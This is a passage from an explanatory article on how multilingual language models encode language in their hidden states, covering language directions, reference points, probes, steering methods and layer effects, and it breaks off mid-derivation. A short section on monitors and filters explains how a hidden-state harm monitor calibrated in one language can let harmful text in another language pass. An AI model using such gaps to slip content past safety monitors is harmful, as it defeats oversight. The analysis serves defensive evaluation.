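# Directions shared between related languages in the hidden states of multilingual language models

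## Language directions and what it means for two languages to share one

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on text in many languages, with one set of parameters for all of them. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that carry information about which language the sentence is in. One direction per language, in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, captures much of that information. The directions for related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Hindi and Urdu, tend to be similar.

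Researchers have found that related languages share directions in the hidden states of several multilingual models, mostly by averaging each language's hidden states and measuring the angles between the averages. The cause is less settled, since common ancestry, a common alphabet, overlapping vocabulary or the mix of training data could each produce shared directions. It is also unclear whether the models use them.

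### From text to hidden states

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that turn text into vectors (lists of numbers) and then revise those vectors step by step. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary: "unhappiness" might become "un", "happi" and "ness". It looks up a starting vector for each token and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Leaving out a rescaling step, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

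middle = x + attention(x)

next x = middle + feedforward(middle)

Here x is a token's current vector. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect a "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately.

Both blocks add to the vector rather than replacing it, so the vector after any layer is the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream for one token after a given layer. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers, so a ten-token sentence yields 160 hidden states, each made up of 2,048 numbers.

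A hidden state has enough numbers to hold different kinds of information separately, in different subspaces. A subspace is the set of points that can be reached by combining a few directions. For example, two directions along a tabletop can reach every point on the table but none above it. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to one subspace stays there until a later layer removes it. A language signal could therefore stay in one subspace while the layers process the content of the sentence in another.

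### Means, directions, probes and steering

Suppose each hidden state had three numbers instead of thousands. Averaging a language's hidden states at one layer over many tokens gives its language mean. The means for four languages might be (2, 1, 0) for English, (2, 4, 1) for Spanish, (2, 4, 2) for Portuguese and (5, 1, 1) for Japanese. Subtracting the English mean from the others gives language directions of (0, 3, 1) for Spanish, (0, 3, 2) for Portuguese and (3, 0, 1) for Japanese. A reference point other than English would give different directions and different angles between them.

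Cosine similarity compares two directions while ignoring their length:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example, it is 0.96 for Spanish and Portuguese and 0.10 for Spanish and Japanese. Many papers instead report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so smaller values mean closer languages.

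In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and computed the mean hidden state for each language in Llama 3.2 1B. Almost every sentence lay nearest to the mean of its own language, even though the translations had the same content. The Spanish and Portuguese clusters lay much closer to each other than either did to French, although all three are Romance languages.

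A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. In the example, a probe that checks whether the second number exceeds 2.5 separates Spanish from English. It would also label Portuguese text as Spanish, and separating Portuguese from Spanish would require the third number. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes to identify whether a sentence was in English, Spanish, French, German or Chinese from the hidden state of its last token. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's accuracy was no better than chance (20%) on the starting vectors and reached 99.8% after the first layer.

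Steering changes the hidden states while the model runs. For example, adding the Spanish direction to an English hidden state of (2.1, 0.8, 0.1) gives (2.1, 3.8, 1.1), which is close to the Spanish mean. Researchers usually multiply the direction by a strength factor before adding it. In one case from *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering across 32 languages, a model answered a Russian question in Russian despite an instruction to respond in English. Adding a difference of language means, without the instruction, made it answer in English.

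### Family, script and contact

Linguists group languages into a family when they descend from a common ancestor, and into a subfamily when that ancestor is more recent. Indo-European is a family, and Romance, Germanic, Slavic and Indo-Aryan are some of its subfamilies. Papers on language models mostly use "family" to mean a subfamily, so a "family direction" is usually a direction for Romance or Slavic, not all of Indo-European.

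Two languages can be alike for reasons other than common descent. They can share a script (a writing system), or their speakers may have lived side by side and borrowed words and grammar from each other, which linguists call areal contact. Related languages often share a script and a history of contact too, so the effects of descent, script and contact are hard to separate.

Hindi and Urdu are very closely related Indo-Aryan languages. Their everyday spoken forms are mutually intelligible, but Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in a form of the Perso-Arabic script. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) computed directions for 19 languages from translations of the same sentences, with English as the reference point. The cosine distance between the Hindi and Urdu directions was 0.024, among the smallest they report, so two directions can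 align without a shared script.

Czech and Russian have a more distant common ancestor. Czech is a West Slavic language written in Latin letters, while Russian is an East Slavic language written in Cyrillic. In *CLaS-Bench* they still fall into one Slavic group with Polish, Slovak and Ukrainian, and the directions for the languages in this group have high cosine similarity with one another.

Kirtane and Huang's clustering paired Bulgarian with Greek, at a distance of 0.041, although Bulgarian is Slavic and Greek forms its own branch of Indo-European. The sample also included Russian, a Slavic language that shares a script with Bulgarian. Centuries of contact in the Balkans might explain the pairing, since they have left Bulgarian and Greek with similar grammar. Both have lost the infinitive, for instance, and both form the future with a particle that comes from a verb meaning "want". Other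 possible explanations are the scripts, since Cyrillic derives largely from the Greek alphabet, or some quirk of how the model handles the two languages. The distance alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Some studies combine the different kinds of similarity. *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* (2026), on the choice of language in multilingual reasoning, counts two languages as having "surface affinity" if they share a family, a script or a region. Both Hindi and Urdu and Bulgarian and Greek qualify as pairs. This category is fine for rough grouping but doesn't help explain why the directions of either pair align.

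### Three claims that need different evidence

"Related languages share a direction" can mean at least three things:

- The similarity claim: directions for related languages point more nearly the same way than directions for unrelated languages do.
- The shared-component claim: the similarity comes from a separable part that is the same in all the related languages, with each language adding something of its own.
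- The use claim: the model's output depends on that shared part.

Each can be true while the ones below it on the list are false.

Angles are enough to support the similarity claim if they come from comparable text at the same layer and are compared with a sensible null, the value expected if the languages had no special relation. Kirtane and Huang clustered random vectors in the same way as their language directions and got an almost flat tree in which everything merged at a high distance. This shows that the groups were not an artifact of the clustering method. But almost any structure in the data would pass this test, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Shuffling the family labels while keeping the real directions is a harder test.

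The shared-component claim says that each direction is a sum:

direction of a language = family part + language's own part

In the three-number example, Spanish (0, 3, 1) and Portuguese (0, 3, 2) could share (0, 3, 0), with Spanish adding (0, 0, 1) and Portuguese adding (0, 0, 2). But they could equally share (0, 3, 1), with Portuguese adding (0, 0, 1) and Spanish adding nothing. The angle between them is the same in both cases. Averaging the two doesn't help much either, because any group of similar arrows has an average that overlaps with every arrow in the group. Researchers would have better evidence of a shared component if they estimated it from Spanish, French and Italian alone, then found it in Portuguese too, but much less of it in German and Japanese.

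In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that similarity alone does not show that a language behaves as a separate variable. In their analysis of three models, English, German, Dutch and Swedish sit roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron that is nearly at right angles to a general Germanic direction, once they correct the angles for correlations in the model's vocabulary. One would expect this shape if the part shared by the family were separable from the parts specific to each language. However, their directions come from the vectors the model uses to choose output words, not from hidden states in the middle of the network.

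Measurement alone cannot establish that a model uses a shared direction. A probe can show that information is present in the hidden states, but Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that because researchers train the probe separately from the model, its success shows only a correlation, and the information may play no part in the model's predictions. In one experiment he describes, a property had the same value in every training example and so was useless for the model's task, yet a probe could still learn to predict it from the hidden states. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

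Showing that a model uses a language direction requires intervening on its hidden states. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) studied XLM-R, a model that fills in missing words in 100 languages. When they shifted its hidden states by the difference between two languages' means, the model predicted many more words of the target language. This is good evidence that a language's whole direction affects the output, but it doesn't isolate the part that related languages share.

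Kirtane and Huang came somewhat closer to testing the family part by swapping directions between languages. On maths problems in 12 languages, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 61.0% without steering, 65.9% with each language's own direction, 63.6% with the direction of the nearest other language, and 62.4% with a random direction of the same length. But the nearest language was often unrelated, as with Swahili for Basque, and the swap again changed the whole direction rather than only the family part. A proper test would add or remove the family part alone and check whether the effect is larger on the family's members than on other languages, and larger than the effect of a random vector of equal length.

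### "Geometric scaffold" and other names

"Geometric scaffold" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term, for a framework that the directions in a language family share and to which each language adds its own differences. Martins and Dunn use "scaffolded" differently, for the idea from earlier work that the dominant language of the training data, usually English, shapes a model's common space for all languages.

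Papers use several terms for this structure, and the terms imply different claims. "Family clustering", or "geometric clustering" in *CLaS-Bench*, describes only similarity. "Shared subspace" suggests that the languages have a part in common, though not always one that reflects language family. Kim and Lee describe mixed subspaces for Spanish, French and German, and point to limited training data and the common alphabet. Marinov and colleagues make the strongest claim with their "hierarchical" structure, which puts family membership and individual language on separate axes.

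### Monitors, filters and interventions

Developers often build a safety tool in one language and then rely on it in many. Suppose a monitor uses hidden states to compute a score for harmful content, and the score happens to include the second number from the three-number example. Spanish and Portuguese text will then score 3 points higher than English text regardless of content, while Japanese text will not. A team that sets its alarm threshold on Spanish data will set it 3 points higher than it would on English data. That threshold will work about as well for Portuguese, but it will let harmful Japanese text through.

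Intervening on one language can likewise affect another. Martins and Dunn describe earlier work on individual neurons in which about a quarter of those active on Japanese tasks were also active on Chinese ones, and switching off the neurons of one language hurt performance in the other. Japanese and Chinese belong to different families but share many written characters, so such side effects need not be limited to languages in the same family.

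Marinov and colleagues suggest that a filter developed in English may partly carry over to Spanish or Portuguese and carry over less well to more distant languages, and that developers could use the geometry to predict where this will happen. They did not build such a filter. English is a Germanic language, while Spanish and Portuguese are Romance languages, so a better test would start with a filter developed in Spanish and compare how well it works in Portuguese and in German.

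## Extracting a direction for each language

To compute a language direction, researchers choose text in each language, run the model on it, average the hidden states at one layer and subtract a reference point. Some of the choices made in these steps change how similar two languages look.

### Choosing the text

The text can be parallel, with translations of the same sentences in every language, or monolingual, with separate text for each language. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) used FLORES-200, a parallel collection that covers 200 languages. Its method, ReCoVeR, uses steering to reduce language confusion, where a model answers in a language the user didn't ask for. *CLaS-Bench* used monolingual web text instead, with 10 million tokens per language for its main method.

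Parallel text helps to cancel content. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of a language part and a content part. Subtracting the English mean from the Spanish mean then gives:

(Spanish part − English part) + (average Spanish content − average English content)

The second bracket is close to zero for translations, but it may not be for monolingual text. If the Spanish text is mostly about football and the English text mostly about software, the "Spanish direction" will point partly from software to football. Collecting more text from the same websites won't fix this, because the difference in topics doesn't average out. Topics could also distort comparisons between related languages. If Spanish and Portuguese websites cover similar topics, their directions will look more alike for a reason unrelated to the languages themselves.

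*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same logic to pairs of texts that differ in some behaviour, noting that taking differences cancels whatever the two halves of a pair share. The calculation doesn't require matching the sentences one by one, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, but both averages must cover the same content.

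The cancellation is only approximate. A model that understands Urdu poorly may represent less of an Urdu sentence's content than of its English translation, and some of that gap will end up in the Urdu direction. The kind of text used also affects how well a direction works. Kirtane and Huang steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with directions from FLORES-200 and with directions from translated questions and answers like those in the test. On maths problems, the FLORES directions raised accuracy by 1 percentage point and the task directions raised it by 4.9. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the FLORES directions lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 58.9%, while the task directions raised it to 64.3%. Both sources were parallel, so parallel text alone doesn't guarantee a direction that works equally well on every task.

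### Running the model and averaging

The model reads each sentence, and the researchers record the hidden state of every token at every layer. Sterz and colleagues average first over the tokens of a sentence and then over sentences. For language l at a given layer, the language mean is

m(l) = (1/N) Σₓ [ (1/Pₓ) Σₚ h(x, p) ]

where N is the number of sentences, Pₓ is the number of tokens in sentence x, and h(x, p) is the hidden state of its p-th token. Every sentence counts equally, however long it is. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), on steering models to write text in low-resource languages, pools all the tokens into a single average, so longer sentences count for more.

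Sterz and colleagues leave out the first token, a marker that the software puts at the start of every text, because they assume that it carries little information about the language. If it were included, the directions would also partly reflect how finely the model splits each language into tokens. In a model that reads from left to right, the marker comes before any of the text, so its hidden state is the same for every language. But it makes up a tenth of a ten-token sentence and only a twentieth of a twenty-token one. Many models split Hindi or Thai into more tokens than English, so the marker would contribute less to their means, and subtraction would not remove it completely.

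Some researchers use only the last token of each text. In Kirtane and Huang's maths test, directions from the last token gave 59.9% accuracy, which was worse than no steering, while directions from the average over all tokens gave 65.9%. Kirtane and Huang suggest that the last position reflects punctuation and other quirks of where a text ends. Kim and Lee's probes identified the language almost perfectly from the last token, so its hidden state contains information about the language, but the average at that position can still be a poor direction for steering.

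Sterz and colleagues also tried a separate direction for each position in the sentence, but this consistently worked worse than one direction per layer. Sentences differ in length and structure, so averaging over many of them left the vectors for different positions nearly the same.

### Subtracting a reference point

A language mean includes everything that text in all languages has in common, so on its own it says little about one language. Kirtane and Huang subtract the English mean:

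d(l) = m(l) − m(English)

Sterz and colleagues subtract the average over all K languages in the collection, which they treat as the content that the languages share:

r(l) = m(l) − c, where c = (1/K) Σₖ m(k)

They then steer from the language of the prompt (the source) to the language of the answer (the target) by adding r(target) − r(source), scaled to a chosen length. The average c cancels, leaving m(target) − m(source). The English mean would cancel in the same way, so the choice of reference point doesn't affect steering between two languages, although it greatly changes the angles between directions.

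Steering with this simple difference works well. In one test, the prompts were mostly not in English and asked for an answer in another language. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 33.1% of its lines in the requested language without steering and 93.7% with it. Steering also raised the share of questions it answered correctly in that language from 16.6% to 25.4%. On a translated knowledge test in five languages, steering changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, which suggests that the vectors interfere little with content.

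*Want Better Synthetic Data?* subtracts the average of the other languages only, in order to remove what all languages share. This sounds different from ReCoVeR's approach, but the direction is the same if every language has equal weight:

m(l) − average of the others = K/(K−1) × r(l)

With 11 languages, as in that study, the vector is 1.1 times as long as ReCoVeR's and makes the same angles with the other languages' vectors.

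### What the reference point does to the angles

In the three-number example, changing the reference point can change the cosine similarity a lot, even though the languages and the model stay the same. With English as the reference point, the similarity was 0.10 for Spanish and Japanese and 0.96 for Spanish and Portuguese. The values are 0.63 and 0.98 for the raw means, and −0.87 and 0.86 after subtracting the average of all four languages.

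To see what to expect when no languages are related, suppose that every language mean is a common centre plus a deviation u. The deviations all have length a and are at right angles to one another. With English as the reference point, the dot product of the directions for languages i and j is

(uᵢ − u_en) · (uⱼ − u_en) = 0 − 0 − 0 + a² = a²

Each direction has squared length 2a², so the cosine is a²/(2a²) = 0.5. English and the two other languages are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the angle at the English corner is 60 degrees. Every pair of directions has this cosine because every direction contains the same −u_en.

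Subtracting the average of K languages lowers the cosine slightly. The dot product becomes −a²/K and the squared length becomes a²(1 − 1/K), so the cosine is −1/(K−1), or about −0.06 for 19 languages. With raw means, the cosine depends on the common centre. If the centre is five times as long as the deviations and at right angles to them, the cosine is 25/26, or about 0.96.

The last column below shows the case where one pair of languages is related, with a cosine of 0.6 between their deviations, and all other pairs are unrelated.

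| Reference point | Cosine if no languages are related | Cosine for the related pair |
|---|---|---|
| Common centre | 0 | 0.60 |
| English mean | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average of 19 languages | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| None (raw means) | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The related pair scores higher than the unrelated pairs in every row, but the gap varies widely. A similarity of 0.8 is much more notable if unrelated languages would score 0 than if they would score 0.5. With raw means, the whole family effect is the difference between 0.96 and 0.98, which is easy to miss.

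Whichever reference point researchers choose, unrelated languages in this setup are all equally similar to one another, so the reference point doesn't by itself create a family pattern. But it does change the null comparison. Kirtane and Huang subtracted the English mean from all the real directions, while their random vectors, at cosine distances of 0.965 to 1.006, had no shared reference point. Subtracting one extra random vector from all the others would make the comparison fairer and reduce the distances to about 0.5.

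The distances could be lower still if English lies further from the centre than other languages, which is plausible for a model trained mostly on English. If the English deviation has length b, the cosine between unrelated languages becomes b²/(a² + b²), which is 0.86 when b is 2.5a. Kirtane and Huang report a distance of 0.136 between Basque and Turkish, which is also a cosine of 0.86, so English's distance from the centre could produce that value without any special similarity between the two languages. It would not explain why Hindi and Urdu are so much closer, at 0.024, because it affects unrelated pairs just as much.

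This also affects averages of several directions. *SteerEval* (2026), which steers models that grade summaries, averages the vectors that lead from five languages to English. If the five languages were unrelated, the English deviation alone would account for five-sixths of the average's squared length, so the part that the directions share may just be their common reference point.

Using English as the reference causes a further problem because English is related to some of the other languages. Suppose that English, German and Dutch all have cosines of 0.6 with one another around the common centre. After subtracting English, German and Dutch have a cosine of 0.5, the same as unrelated languages such as Japanese and Turkish have after the same subtraction, because it removes what German and Dutch share with English. German and French have a cosine of 0.32. An English reference can therefore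 hide much of the similarity among Germanic languages while preserving the similarity among Romance or Slavic languages.

Subtracting the average of all languages avoids singling one out, but the average depends on the sample. If half the languages are Romance, the average will be close to the Romance means, and subtracting it will remove part of what they share. The directions also add up to zero, so they can't all be similar to one another. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), which subtracts the mean of all other languages, reports a shared component across families as well as groupings within them. If it compares the same languages whose mean it subtracts, that component can't be common to all of them.

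### Other ways to get a direction

Averaging is the simplest approach, and *CLaS-Bench* compares it with five others:

- A linear probe learns to tell the target language from a balanced mix of the others, and its weights serve as the direction.
- Linear discriminant analysis starts from the difference between the target mean and the mean of the others, then corrects it for how much the hidden states vary within each group.
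- Principal component analysis finds the 20 directions along which the target language's own hidden states vary most. The steering vector is the part of the current hidden state that lies in those directions.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. The method takes the difference of means between features instead of between hidden states.
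- The neuron method finds individual neurons that are active mainly for one language or a few. It raises those of the target language and can also switch off those of other languages.

The benchmark consists of 70 open-ended questions, such as a request to explain quantum computing, in 32 languages. Native speakers corrected the machine translations. For each target language, the model receives the questions in all 32 languages, 2,240 prompts in total, and steering should make it answer in the target language. A language classifier checks which language the answer is in, and another language model rates how relevant and coherent the answer is. The score is the harmonic mean of the two results:

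score = 2 × forcing × relevance / (forcing + relevance)

Forcing is the percentage of answers in the target language. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a method can't do well by producing nonsense in the right language. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each method at its chosen layer and strength:

| Method | Forcing | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
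| Difference of means | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Linear probe | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 |
| Principal components | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 |

Asking in English for the target language scored 67.7. The difference of means scored above 90 for 19 of the 32 languages, but only 8.5 for Tibetan and 15.6 for Maltese. Directions therefore vary in quality across languages, and comparing a weak one with those of related languages could be unreliable.

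With the probe and discriminant analysis, the answers were mostly relevant but in the wrong language, so the steering often had little effect. One prompt in 32 is already in the target language, so a model unaffected by the steering would still get a forcing score of about 3. The probe scored 3.2 for Georgian and 3.3 for Kazakh. Steering with principal components changed the language about half the time but ruined the answers.

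The top two steering methods swap places on Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for multilingual use. Neurons scored 84.2 and the difference of means 83.1, far ahead of the other steering methods tested, including probes (15.0) and principal components (7.1). The English instruction scored higher than all of them, at 90.2.

### Why a good classifier can steer badly

A classifier needs a direction that separates two groups, whereas steering needs one that moves a hidden state from one group to the other. These can be quite different. Suppose that Spanish hidden states are 3 higher than English ones in their first number and 1 higher in their second. Within each language, the first number varies a lot, with a variance of 9, and the second varies little, with a variance of 0.25. If the two vary independently, discriminant analysis divides each difference by its variance:

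(3/9, 1/0.25) = (0.33, 4)

The second number is the more reliable clue, so this direction points almost entirely along it. But adding a vector of the right length (3.16) in this direction changes the first number by only 0.26 instead of 3, and the second by 3.15 instead of 1. The classifier scores the result as strongly Spanish, but it is far from the Spanish mean. Its second number is more than four standard deviations above that mean, in a range that text rarely produces.

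Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three models, though for truthfulness and sentiment instead of language. They used a family of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

where Δ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within the two groups and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to discriminant analysis, and a very large one gives the plain difference of means. They set the steering strength so that every direction had the same side effect, measured by how much it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences.

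The best directions for classification had a small λ, and the best for steering lay closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best classifier steered 21–64% as strongly as the difference of means. For sentiment, the best classifier steered about as well as the difference of means, and some directions between the two steered 27–56% better. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for both purposes.

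Principal components capture the largest variation in the hidden states, which may have nothing to do with language. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives an example where every positive hidden state equals its negative counterpart plus the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly, while the main component of the hidden states can be almost perpendicular to it. The version in *CLaS-Bench* also subtracts the target language's mean before looking for components, which removes the information that a difference of means uses. For Spanish, the remaining components describe how Spanish sentences differ from one another, so it isn't surprising that amplifying them damages the content.

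Im and Li also prove that, for paired examples, the mean difference v minimises the average of |h₊ − h₋ − v|², where h₊ and h₋ are the positive and negative hidden states. This follows because the mean of a set of points has the smallest average squared distance to them. But the vector that brings the hidden states closest together need not have the best effect on the output. Their experiments are better evidence of that effect. On a refusal test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, accuracy was 90% with the mean difference, 80% with a classifier and 64% with the main component of the differences.

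A classifier sometimes finds nearly the same direction as the mean difference. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the two directions had average cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 in three of four cases, and 0.80 in the fourth, where the two groups overlapped more. The directions could still differ for languages, even though languages are easy to tell apart. When groups are completely separate, many directions classify perfectly, and Sadeghi and Becker point out that a lightly constrained probe then tends towards the one with the widest gap between the groups. That direction depends on the examples nearest the boundary, not on the averages.

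### How far to trust the ranking

*CLaS-Bench* gave the methods different amounts of data and warns that this may affect the comparison. The difference of means and the neuron method used 10 million tokens per language. Principal components used 500,000 and discriminant analysis 100,000, because both need covariance matrices that take a lot of computation. The sparse autoencoders were also available for only five layers.

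*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) compares the methods more evenly, using vectors from 100 sentence pairs per language. Models were asked to translate English sentences, but the prompt didn't name the target language, so only the steering specified it. Each method's score was the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by a standard measure of translation quality. On Llama 3.1 8B, discriminant analysis scored 22.7 and the difference of means scored 22.2. On Gemma 3 1B, a smaller Google model, discriminant analysis scored 2.0 and the difference of means scored 15.3. Principal components scored below 4 on all three models tested.

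Principal components therefore still perform poorly with equal data, while whether discriminant analysis does poorly depends on the model and setup. A shortage of data can't easily explain the low score of discriminant analysis in *CLaS-Bench*, because it did much better relative to the difference of means with only 100 sentences.

The methods in *CLaS-Bench* also differ in their reference point. The difference of means subtracts the mean of the prompt's own language, so it pushes the model away from that language as well as towards the target. Sterz and colleagues subtract the source direction for this reason, to discourage the model from answering in the language of the prompt. The probe and discriminant analysis compare the target with a mixture of all other languages, so they use the same vector whatever language the prompt is in. Some of the gap between the methods may therefore come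 from the reference point rather than from how well each method finds a language direction. Computing the difference of means against the same mixture would show how much.

### Directions from monolingual text

Parallel text is hard to find for many languages. LangFIR needs only a small amount of text in the target language, plus a sparse autoencoder that someone has already trained for the model. Wong and colleagues noticed that many of the features active in, say, Polish text respond to things like punctuation and spacing that occur in every language. They use random tokens to find these features and remove them:

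1. Take about 100 sentences in the target language, and for each one generate a sequence of random tokens of similar length.
2. Run both through the model and the sparse autoencoder.
3. Keep the features that are active in nearly all the real sentences.
4. Remove those that are also active in nearly all the random sequences.

The steering vector is the sum of the remaining features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's average activation in the target language. The random sequences serve a similar purpose to the reference point by showing what the model does with any text, whatever the language.

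On Llama 3.1 8B, the filter removed almost all features, typically leaving fewer than five per language. Without the filter, the share of outputs in the right language was about 18 times lower. Steering worked about as well with 10 sentences as with 100. Across the three models, LangFIR averaged 21.8 on the translation test, compared with 20.5 for the difference of means, which used parallel text. This small advantage shows that parallel text isn't essential for steering. An explicit instruction scored higher than both, at 30.8. When the model had to read an English passage and answer questions about it in another language, however, LangFIR scored 19.4 and the instruction 10.8.

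Removing a language's features from the hidden states made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had little effect on others. However, removing the few English features changed almost nothing. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model mixes English with general concepts, which would make English features hard to isolate. If so, English is also an awkward reference point, since subtracting its mean could remove some of those general concepts too.

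LangFIR directions may not be ideal for studying language families, because the filter removes features that respond to any text but would probably keep a feature for Romance languages in general. That feature would then appear in both the Spanish and the Portuguese vector. Wong and colleagues found that each language's strongest feature was barely active on the other languages they checked, but they checked only English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese. Of these, only English and German belong to the same subfamily, and the English feature was barely active even on English. Measuring the Portuguese feature's activation on Spanish text would test more directly whether it marks Portuguese alone or something the two languages share.

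## Choosing the layer

A language has a separate mean, and so a separate direction, at every layer. Hidden states depend heavily on the language in the first layers, where they are still close to the input tokens, and in the last layers, where they are close to a prediction of the next word. The middle layers can do more processing that is similar in every language, such as tracking who did what to whom. Two languages can therefore look closely related at one layer and much less so at another.

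Papers use "language information" for three different things:

- Readability is whether a probe can identify the language from the hidden states.
- Separation is how far apart the language means lie.
- Steerability is how much the output changes when researchers add a language direction.

Suppose that English and Spanish hidden states differ in one number. At an early layer, the means are 0 and 1, and the standard deviation within each language is 0.1. A probe with its threshold at 0.5 makes almost no mistakes. At a late layer, the means are 0 and 10, and the standard deviation is 1. A probe with its threshold at 5 is exactly as accurate as the first, although the means are ten times as far apart. Neither the probe's accuracy nor the distance between the means shows how adding the difference to an English hidden state would affect the model's output, because that depends on whether the remaining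 layers amplify the change, undo it or are unaffected by it.

### Depth in XLM-R

Chang and colleagues compared 88 languages at each of the 12 layers of XLM-R, whose hidden states have 768 numbers. For each language and layer, they computed the language mean μ and the directions along which that language's hidden states vary most. They kept enough directions to cover most of the variation, typically about 335. They then removed everything that lay outside those directions:

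projection(x) = μ + VVᵀ(x − μ)

The columns of V are the directions, and VVᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along them. Projecting a language's hidden states this way made XLM-R only slightly worse at predicting missing words. Using another language's mean and directions made it much worse. When the researchers kept the language's own mean and changed only the directions, projecting in the middle layers made predictions only moderately worse than using the language's own directions did. So in those layers, languages vary in similar ways around different means.

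A second comparison ignored the means and looked only at the covariance matrices K of two languages, A and B:

distance = √(Σ log²(λᵢ)), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K_A⁻¹K_B

Each eigenvalue is the ratio of the two languages' variances along one direction, so the distance is zero if the variances are equal in every direction. For scale, the researchers measured the distance between a language's subspace and a rotated or stretched copy of it. Spanish and Chinese at layer 8 were as far apart as a subspace and a copy rotated by two degrees. That is a bigger change than it sounds, because the rotation turns hundreds of dimensions at once. Still, the average distance in layers 6 to 11 corresponded to a rotation of less than five degrees, and the subspaces were less alike in the early layers.

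In XLM-R, the axes along which the language means differed changed little with depth. Chang and colleagues used discriminant analysis to find the axes that best separated the languages at layer 8, then projected hidden states from other layers onto them. The projections looked nearly identical for layers 5 to 9 and similar for layers 3 to 11. The language signal seems to stay mostly unchanged in these layers while the model processes other information.

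On the first two axes, languages clustered loosely by family in the middle layers, but more by script in the early layers and the last one. Hindi and Urdu, which use different scripts, should therefore be more similar in the middle layers. This is only a rough guide to where family structure appears, because it comes from looking at plots of two axes out of a possible 87, and 52 of the 88 languages were Indo-European.

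In the same study, shifting hidden states from one language's mean to another's and projecting them onto the new language's subspace raised the share of predicted tokens in the new language's vocabulary from 10% to 47%. The share from the original language fell from 75% to 21%. The researchers changed one layer at a time but averaged the results over all layers, so these figures don't show which layer works best.

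### Separation in Llama

*CLaS-Bench* includes several measurements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Measurement | Change with depth |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between language vectors | Falls steadily and is lowest in layers 22–32 |
| Accuracy of linear probes | Above 99% from layer 14 onwards |
| Number of language-specific neurons | Rises sharply from layer 16, with most in layers 24–28 |
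| Fisher ratio | Peaks in the late layers |

The Fisher ratio is the squared distance between two groups' means divided by the variance within the groups. *CLaS-Bench* concludes that language-specific information is concentrated in roughly the second half of the network and that early layers are language-agnostic. The same concentration in later layers appears in Aya-Expanse-8B.

This is a reasonable claim about how separate the languages are, but not about how well a probe can identify them, since Kim and Lee found probe accuracy above 90% at every layer after the input embeddings. The neuron count would also miss a language signal spread thinly over thousands of neurons, even if a probe could read that signal perfectly.

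The falling cosine similarity has a different meaning depending on the reference point. In the earlier example with raw means, unrelated languages had a cosine of 0.96 because the common centre was five times as long as their deviations from it. If the deviations grow to half the centre's length, the cosine falls to 0.80, even though the angles between the deviations haven't changed. A fall in cosine similarity between centred directions would mean that those angles had grown.

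These measurements also don't show at which depth related languages are most alike. The cosine curve averages over language pairs, and *CLaS-Bench* finds family clusters in matrices that average over all layers. In those matrices, two languages with a similarity of 0.9 in the first half of the network and 0.1 in the second would get the same score as two that stay at 0.5 throughout.

### How strength changes with depth

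*CLaS-Bench* steers Llama by adding a vector of fixed length. In the early layers, a length of 1 is enough for a steering score above 80. Later layers need a longer vector, and the benchmark's top score of 84.5 comes from a length of 5 around layer 20. Strong steering in the early layers makes the text incoherent, while the late layers tolerate it. *CLaS-Bench* interprets this as a sign that late layers store language in a more modular way, so that steering can change it without disturbing much else.

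A simpler explanation is that hidden states get longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows why this should happen. Suppose that each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. The cross terms cancel on average, so after L layers the expected squared length is

1 + 1 + … + 1 = L

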